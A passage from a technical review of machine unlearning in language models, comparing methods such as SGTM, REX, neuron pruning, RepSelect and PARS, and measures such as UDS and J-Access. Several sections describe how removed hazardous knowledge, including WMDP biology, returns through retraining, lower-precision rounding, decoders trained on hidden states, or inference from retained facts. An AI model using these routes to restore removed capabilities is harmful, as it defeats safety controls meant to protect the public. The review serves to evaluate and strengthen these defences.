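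Their version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), calculates all the gradients normally and then sets the ones for protected weights to zero. It also covers every layer. If the aim is to remove biology, the rules are:

| Training text | Parameters in use | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only those reserved for biology |
| Labelled as other topics | All except those reserved for biology | All except those reserved for biology |
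| No confident label | All | All |

The middle row trains the rest of the model to work without the biology parameters, so zeroing them at the end does less damage.

#### Leaks from unlabelled text

Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons for Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about a million Spanish tokens, so by this measure less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model.

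The leak was smaller in larger models, but the models tested had only 8 to 64 million parameters, so it is risky to assume that the trend holds for LLMs a thousand times larger.

#### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model and English Wikipedia, where about 4% of the tokens came from biology articles. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

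The compute penalty measures the damage. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could match the damaged model's performance with 38% less computing. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

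The filters have negative penalties for general knowledge because they replace the removed articles with more text on other topics. SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter. The paper gives SGTM's penalty for general knowledge as 5% in one place and 6% in another. Either would matter a lot to a company training a frontier model, and the 38% penalty on subjects like medicine may matter more.

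#### Relearning

Shilov and colleagues then retrained all the models' parameters on an equal mixture of biology and other text. They counted the steps each model needed to become as good at biology as a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

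The SGTM model took seven times as long as the RMU model to recover its biology knowledge, and about as long as models that had never trained on the labelled biology articles. Because SGTM had left the model slightly worse in general, the researchers repeated the test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at a similar level of general knowledge. In this test, the SGTM model took about as long to recover as the weak filter model. It recovered faster at first, which suggests that some of the biology was only suppressed.

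These results are good evidence that SGTM produces a model with little knowledge of biology, but weaker evidence that deleting parameters removes that knowledge. The model's compute penalty on biology was already 85% before the researchers zeroed the reserved parameters, mostly because it had too few parameters to learn biology properly. In a version with more reserved neurons and looser masks, the penalty rose from 30% before zeroing to 88% after. Zeroing caused much more of the penalty in that version, but the relearning test used the stricter version.

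With SGTM, developers have to choose what to remove before training begins, so they can't use it to meet a deletion request about a finished model. It could suit a developer who wants to give vetted researchers the full model and everyone else the reduced one.

### Is the problem the search or the deletion?

Cloud and colleagues suggest that pruned models often relearn quickly because, after training, it is hard to find the exact part responsible for a skill. The SGTM results fit this explanation. Like selective pruning, SGTM deletes knowledge by zeroing neurons, but the SGTM model was slow to relearn. If the zeroed neurons hold the knowledge, the removal can probably last.

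A better search might still not be enough for an ordinary model. The postal addresses in Chang and colleagues' test may share neurons, in which case no set of neurons holds one address and nothing else. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, using SGTM for a varying share of the training steps produced models that separated knowledge to different degrees. Unlearning did less damage to the better-separated models, without any improvement in the search. So the problem lies partly in the search and partly in the way ordinary training mixes knowledge together.

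In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to separate hazardous knowledge after ordinary training. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each feed-forward block consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX copies the experts that are used more for hazardous text than for general text, and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, general text updates only the original experts, and both update the router. The developer then deletes the copies.

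Some hazardous knowledge remains in the original experts and in parts that this training never changes, so REX finishes with a light round of RMU. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with about 35 billion parameters, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would score 25%. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of standard training data then raised it to 42.8%. With RMU alone, the same fine-tuning raised accuracy from 44.1% to 78.3%.

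REX's results are the best sign so far that a developer can move knowledge in a large, finished model and then delete it. But REX puts the removable experts back for the fine-tuning and takes them out afterwards, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so retraining could restore more of the knowledge than it did in these tests.

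## What can be recovered after the edit

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran the most direct test of whether a concept stays removed after neuron pruning. They found that pruning half of a small language model's neurons can remove a skill, but two passes over the training data can restore almost all of it.

### Retraining after pruning

Lo and colleagues trained small models, including DistilBERT (66 million parameters) and DistilGPT2 (82 million), to find names in text and label them as people, places, organisations or other things. To remove the concept of place names, they compared each neuron's average activation on place names with its average on other words, then ranked the neurons by the size of the difference. They zeroed the weights of the top half of the neurons and retrained the models on the same task.

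The table gives F1 scores for all kinds of names. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of real names it finds, and a perfect score is 1. An epoch is one pass over the training data.

| Model | Neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2 | Place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
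| DistilGPT2 | Random | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost the skill and regained it quickly. But the pruning removed more than one concept, because it destroyed the model's ability to recognise names of every kind. The retraining data also included correct labels for place names. Recovery took two epochs, which is not clearly faster than the three the original models needed to learn the task. The experiment shows that half the neurons are enough to relearn the task, but it is weaker evidence that the concept survived the pruning.

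In DistilGPT2, pruning the place-name neurons did less harm than pruning random ones. This suggests that Lo and colleagues' ranking missed the neurons most important to this model, although they take the fall in F1 as confirmation that they had removed important features.

They also examined which layers held the concept before and after. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had 22% of the neurons that responded strongly to place names, and layer 4 had 14%. After retraining, the last layer had 9% and layer 4 had 20%. Some shift towards earlier layers was likely anyway, because the pruning had removed the most responsive neurons, many of them in the last layers. The results for DistilGPT2 are harder to interpret because the last layer's share before pruning is 26% in one table and 7% in another, for what should be the same model. In GPT-2, the third model, the concept spread fairly evenly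 across the layers instead of moving to earlier ones.

Some neurons that came to represent the concept after pruning had already responded to something related. One DistilBERT neuron responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" before pruning. After two epochs it responded to "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and by the eighth epoch "Bronze" and "Egyptian" were again among its strongest words. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to relearn the concept, though they warn against drawing a definite link. When they repeated the experiment with people's names, the words that neurons in DistilBERT's last two layers responded to had little in common with those they had responded to before.

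These results come from one labelling task and very small models. The paper lists GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters but reports results for only 12 layers, which matches the smallest version, with about 124 million parameters. The neurons may also differ from those in selective pruning. Their numbering fits 768 per layer, the length of DistilBERT's token vectors, so each is probably one coordinate of the vector passed between layers. An LLM that has lost a fact or a skill could behave quite differently.

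### Self-repair without retraining

Pruning part of a model may also make no difference because the rest of the model compensates immediately, without any change to the remaining weights. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew its severed heads.

Suppose a neuron in layer 10 raises the score of the word "Seattle" by 4 points. A backup neuron in layer 15 does nothing while that score is high, but adds 3 points when it is low. Pruning the first neuron lowers the final score by only 1 point. A neuron that normally lowers the score can also partly offset the pruning, because it becomes less active once the score has fallen.

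Self-repair can cause methods that test neurons one at a time to miss important ones. It is why Pochinkov and Schoots recalculated their scores after each round of pruning. It may also explain why code accuracy sometimes rose as they pruned more neurons, although they did not trace the cause.

Self-repair happens on the next prompt, so any test of the pruned model's outputs already includes its effect. Relearning changes the weights, so a model can pass every output test and still recover the knowledge later. DistilGPT2's small loss after pruning could be due to self-repair or a poor ranking, and the experiment can't separate the two.

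### Selective pruning under relearning

Pochinkov and Schoots left relearning tests of selective pruning to future work. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues ran such tests on LLMs in *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026). They removed knowledge of TOFU's invented authors from two sizes of Llama 3.2, then retrained each model for one epoch. The table gives extraction strength, where a higher score means the model remembers more of the answers. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. FRP is the researchers' own pruning method.

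| Model and method | After unlearning | After retraining on retain set | After retraining on both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 billion parameters** | | | |
| Never trained on forget set | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| GradDiff | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |
| Selective pruning | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.237 |
| FRP | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 |
| **3 billion parameters** | | | |
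| Never trained on forget set | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.082 |
| GradDiff | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.553 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.755 |
| Selective pruning | 0.187 | 0.299 | 0.443 |
| FRP | 0.093 | 0.127 | 0.195 |

In the smaller model, selective pruning resisted recovery better than the three methods that don't prune. In the larger one, NPO removed more initially and less came back. In both, the pruned model regained far more than a model never trained on the authors could learn from the same text. This is evidence against Pochinkov and Schoots' guess that pruning removes a behaviour instead of hiding it, at least for facts like these.

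How far retraining restores a pruned weight depends on the retraining text. If a weight multiplies an activation x, its gradient is x times the gradient of the weight's output, so the weight hardly changes when x is close to zero on that text. Retraining on the retain set alone therefore can't do much to restore a weight that only the forget set uses. Text from the forget set activates the weight again, so retraining on it can restore the weight. Even if the pruned weight doesn't recover, other weights can learn to do the same job, so the removed knowledge may still return.

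#### Predicting which edits will last

Earlier work had suggested that unlearning lasts longer when it moves the weights further from their original values. Chen and colleagues argue that it matters more which weights move. They define a weight's importance to the forget set as

F = |W| · x_f / (x_r + ε)

where |W| is the size of the weight, and x_f and x_r are the typical strengths of its input on the forget and retain sets. This resembles the score in selective pruning, but it applies to individual weights. Swapping x_f and x_r gives the importance to the retain set, R. If D is the list of squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, the predictor is

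FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

FRAG is high when the edit falls mainly on weights that matter to the forget set. Across 30 unlearned models, those with higher FRAG scores tended to recover less knowledge (rank correlation −0.78). The correlation for total distance was −0.36. Without the FRP models, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for total distance.

FRAG gives pruning methods far higher scores than methods that change every weight a little. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks methods in the second group only roughly, and it can also misrank methods from one group against those from the other. In the 3-billion-parameter model, selective pruning scored 0.94 and NPO scored 0.002, yet on average across the retraining tests, twice as much knowledge returned after selective pruning as after NPO.

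FRP zeroes the weights that rank high on F and low on R, with some preference for large weights. After retraining on both sets, it had the lowest extraction strength of any unlearning method in both model sizes. In the larger model, though, NPO and RMU scored lower before retraining and after retraining on the retain set alone, and neither pruning method preserved general performance as well as RMU did. Longer retraining also brought most of the answers back. These results are for the smaller model with 10% of the authors in the forget set, and retraining on both sets:

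| Method | Before retraining | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on forget set | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.126 | 0.365 |
| RMU | 0.035 | 0.461 | 0.936 | 0.999 |
| NPO | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.404 | 0.820 |
| FRP | 0.062 | 0.120 | 0.318 | 0.752 |

After ten epochs, even the model with no earlier training on the authors was learning answers about them from the retraining text, but the FRP model scored twice as high. Something that helped it relearn must have remained in the weights that FRP didn't zero.

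Selective pruning looked more durable on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, but it had removed much less. In Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 51.5%, only about a fifth of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. Retraining on the retain set left accuracy at 51.3%. RMU lowered it further, to 47.9%, but the same retraining raised it to 55.2%. FRP lowered it to 42.9%, where it stayed after retraining, but also lowered the MMLU score by 12 points. The researchers did not retrain these models on the hazardous material, though retraining on the removed material had been the harder test on TOFU.

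### Editing directions that retraining doesn't use

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, looked for a more durable edit among directions in the model's activations. They first found the top principal components, the directions in which activations vary most on the forget set. On hazardous biology text, these represented common words and broad topics such as "virus", which the model also needs for ordinary text. Components with little variation were more specific to the forget set.

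They then retrained Llama-3.1-8B on forget text for 50 steps and looked at which components the weight changes affected. The top 50 components accounted for 34% of the change within the components they analysed, compared with 33% to 41% for existing unlearning methods. These methods were therefore damaging general knowledge and changing the same broad directions that retraining would later change back.

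RepSelect weakens these directions before it edits the model. It collects the weight gradient on the forget set and splits it into components, each with a singular value λᵢ that measures its strength. For the strongest 512, it multiplies the component by

λ_min / λᵢ

where λ_min is the smallest singular value in that group. A component 20 times as strong as the weakest keeps only 5% of its strength. The share of RepSelect's own edit in the top 50 was about 6%.

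The researchers tested RepSelect on three models and five datasets, which covered hazardous knowledge, facts about real people, abusive replies and flattery. They retrained each unlearned model for ten epochs on similar unwanted text and recorded the highest probability it gave to the unwanted answers. RepSelect lowered this probability from the original model's level by 4 to 40 times as much as the best competing method. For Llama on hazardous biology, the probability was 1.7% after unlearning and rose to only 3.3% after retraining.

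Part of the lead comes from a strict limit on damage. Each method had to stop once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had changed by a small fixed amount, and by then NPO and RMU had removed almost no hazardous biology knowledge. RepSelect's effect can also be small even when its lead is a large multiple. On replies that condone animal abuse, its final per-token probability was only about 13% below the original. Sondej and colleagues point out that a particular 50-token reply would therefore become about a thousand times less likely. But such a reply can be worded in many ways, and the overall chance of producing one could fall by much less.

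None of the five rival methods edits a single layer or prunes neurons. RMU, which usually changes three transformer layers, is the most local of them. RepSelect edits feed-forward blocks throughout the model, so its success is evidence for choosing directions carefully, but little evidence for restricting the edit to one place. Sondej and colleagues avoided TOFU because unlearning may look more durable on facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning than on facts from the model's original training. The same doubt applies to the TOFU results for selective pruning.

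### Why rounding can undo unlearning

Forgotten text can return without any retraining when someone stores the model at lower precision. According to *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Zhang, Wang and others found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) that this restored much of what unlearning had removed. This happens because unlearning often changes each weight only slightly, and rounding erases the change.

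Storing a model in 4 bits can reverse unlearning, because each weight is rounded to one of only 16 values. Suppose these values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so the stored weight is the same as if unlearning had never happened. Pruning changes the weight from 0.52 to 0, and rounding leaves it at 0. An edit that zeroes weights should therefore resist this kind of reversal, except where the weights were already close to zero. This conclusion rests on arithmetic alone, as none of these studies measured selective pruning after rounding.

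Making larger changes is only a partial defence, as FOM-UL's losses at 4-bit precision showed. But rounding doesn't always restore much of the removed knowledge. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, stored unlearned TOFU models with 1 billion parameters at 4-bit precision. Among models that had passed as unlearned and kept at least 80% of their general performance, extraction strength had an average stability of 0.97, on a scale where 1 means no change. For a single model, that would be a shift of about 6%. They didn't test neuron pruning or single-layer edits. Both findings may be right if some unlearning runs change the weights more than others.

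### The Unlearning Depth Score

Relearning tests are slow, and their results depend on the retraining text. Lee and colleagues designed the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) to measure directly how much of a fact remains in a model's hidden states. It compares three models: the full model, trained on all the data; a retain model, trained without the forget set; and the unlearned model.

For each fact, the test works as follows:

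1. Give the full model the question and the correct answer, and record the log-probability it assigns to the answer's tokens.
2. Run the retain model on the same text. At one layer, copy its hidden states for the positions that predict the answer into the full model, then let the full model's later layers finish.
3. Record how far the answer's log-probability falls. Call this Δ₁, and repeat for every layer.
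4. Do the same with hidden states from the unlearned model to get Δ₂.

The unlearned model's states should harm the prediction as much as the retain model's do if unlearning has removed the fact from a layer, and not at all if the fact is intact. The share erased at each layer is Δ₂/Δ₁, limited to the range 0 to 1. UDS averages these shares, giving more weight to layers with a larger Δ₁ and ignoring those where Δ₁ is at most 0.05. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means the model looks as though it never learned it.

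The table shows several layers from a real case. The answer was "historical fiction", and the developers had trained the model to prefer replies like "I don't know".

| Layer | Δ₁, retain model | Δ₂, unlearned model | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 |

The overall score was 0.21, so most of the fact was still there. A score based on the logit lens was 0.80, which would suggest that unlearning had removed most of it. The unlearned model had shifted its hidden states into a form that the full model's later layers could decode but the lens couldn't. This weakens Li and colleagues' logit-lens evidence that their edits had removed answers from the intermediate layers.

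UDS can miss what happens in the early layers. The full model still contains the answer, so if it receives altered states in an early layer, its later layers can still retrieve the fact. Δ₁ is then close to zero and the layer doesn't count toward the score, as with layers 0 to 5 in this example. The score therefore measures whether the answer appears in later hidden states, and may miss weights that could supply it but are currently inactive. It also can't detect overshooting, because it is capped at 1.

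Lee and colleagues tested whether UDS could separate 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 that weren't. The model trained on the forget set had the lower score in about 97% of pairs, the best result among 20 measures. A threshold of 0.77 separated the two groups best.

They then applied UDS to 150 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, made with eight methods. For each method, they selected the version with the best balance of forgetting, privacy and general performance, without using UDS. Only two of the eight scored above 0.77 on UDS. AltPO, which trains the model to give plausible alternative answers, scored 0.82, and UNDIAL, which adjusts the model's own predictions, scored 0.87. NPO scored 0.62 and RMU 0.67. UNDIAL did very badly on membership inference, so a good UDS doesn't guarantee privacy.

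Depth also varied by type of question. In one model trained to say "I don't know", UDS was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for names, titles and other answers. None of the eight methods prunes neurons or edits a single layer as SLUG does, so the depth of unlearning from pruning and single-layer edits remains unmeasured.

### J-Access: a forecast for the model, not for the fact

A trace of removed knowledge inside a model matters more if it predicts which knowledge will return. Song and colleagues tested this with a measure called J-Access on 398 unlearned models that other researchers had released. The models were made with the same eight methods, none of which prunes neurons or edits a single layer.

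J-Access uses the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later hidden state changes when a number in an earlier one changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over ordinary text to estimate what the skipped layers would have done, then converts the result into scores for words. A fact counts as accessible if a word linked to it, usually part of the author's name, ranks in the top ten at any of the chosen layers and positions. The test includes only questions where the model's output doesn't contain the linked words.

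If A is the share of these questions with an accessible fact, the score is

(A_unlearned − A_retain) / (A_original − A_retain)

Suppose the shares are 60% for the unlearned model, 20% for the retain model and 80% for the original. The score is 40/60, or 0.67, so unlearning has closed a third of the gap between the original and the retain model. The median score for the 398 models was 0.69, and 85% of them had more accessible facts than the retain model. The median was 0 for NPO and 1 for one of the "I don't know" methods.

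Song and colleagues then retrained a selection of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with higher J-Access scores recovered in fewer steps (rank correlation −0.70). The score's correlation with the amount of knowledge that returned, beyond what the retain model gained from the same retraining, was 0.35. A version that also covered words from the answers had a higher correlation, 0.71 within methods. But among models that had passed the standard test of forgetting, where a forecast would be most useful, the original score's correlation was only 0.18.

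The score did not predict which facts would come back. When one fact that returned was paired with one that didn't, the score ranked them correctly 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning often blocks a route that many facts share, so retraining on a few of them reopens it for the rest. If so, a small edit could suppress a large forget set without changing the weights that store it.

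Training a model to lower its own J-Access score reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%, and UDS barely changed. The training had made the facts harder to detect with J-Access. Versions of GradDiff and RMU with UDS scores near 1 had return rates of at most 2.5%, compared with 70% to 80% for versions with low scores. Post-hoc unlearning can therefore be fairly durable on TOFU with the right settings, although the comparison doesn't include the RMU models' general performance.

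### Training a decoder on hidden states

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (September 2026), Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues looked for leaks of forgotten knowledge by training a new decoder for each layer. Each decoder was a copy of the model's final step, which turns a hidden state into words. They trained it on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the other 20%.

In one example, the question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. After NPO, the model answered 2004, but a decoder at layer 28 of 31 answered 2005. Hidden layers also usually revealed more than the output did on TOFU, news articles and WMDP biology questions, including after RMU, which had looked safe under simpler probes.

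A mathematical argument shows how this can happen. Adding the same number to every word score doesn't change the probabilities a model computes from those scores. So if moving a hidden state in some direction adds nearly the same amount to every score, the model can keep information along that direction without showing it in its output. The proof shows only that this is possible, so the decoders are needed to show that it actually happens.

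A trained decoder can also learn answers from its training data, which includes most of the forgotten questions, and the held-out questions come from the same set. The fair baseline is a decoder trained on a model that never had the knowledge. Only leakage above that level must have come from the unlearned model.

The relearning results have a similar problem. On news articles, Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how closely models could continue the forgotten text, before and after 75 steps of retraining on a small part of it:

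| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

The original model scored 56.3. GradDiff and SimNPO ended well above that, so retraining must have taught them some of the text afresh. PARS, the researchers' own method, trains the model against the decoders. They say it allowed 61% less verbatim recall after retraining than SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist relearning, but the scores in their table give a difference of 35%.

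This study includes a partly local method, SURE, which changes only selected parts of the model. Almost as much of the removed knowledge came back after SURE as after NPO. None of the methods in the study prunes neurons or edits only one layer.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tested methods that edit located parameters and methods that fine-tune the model. They found that a simple linear classifier could still tell forgotten examples from others using the hidden states. This is a weaker leak than recovering an answer, and the classifier might recognise the forgotten authors by their names or subjects, which any model's hidden states would reflect.

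### Working out a deleted fact

A model may be able to work out a deleted fact from others it still has. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter books. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can infer it if it retains the fact that Arthur and Molly Weasley are the parents of both.

Their method, DUMIC, chooses which supporting facts to remove, and an existing unlearning method removes them. DUMIC first searches the model for chains of facts that connect the two people. The Jacobian lens helps by revealing related names that don't appear in the model's answers. DUMIC then discards chains that don't imply the target. Finally, it looks for the set of facts whose removal would break every remaining chain and in which the model has the lowest total confidence.

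Suppose the model has these confidences:

| Parent | Parent of Ron | Parent of Ginny |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Molly | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Each row is a separate chain, and removing either fact breaks it. Removing both facts about Ginny breaks every chain with the lowest total, 1.3, compared with 3.0 for removing all four facts. The model would then no longer know who Ginny's parents are, although nobody asked for that to be removed.

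Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B and report that the models could still reliably infer a fact when only that fact had been removed. The problem doesn't depend on where an edit is made. Even if pruning erased every trace of the target fact, the model could still infer it by combining the facts about the parents.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the unlearning. A model retrained without the sentence about Ron and Ginny could make the same inference, so the inference is consistent with exact unlearning. That standard may be enough for a request to delete one record. If the aim is to stop the model from revealing a private or dangerous fact, the gap is serious, because the developer would also have to identify the facts that imply it.
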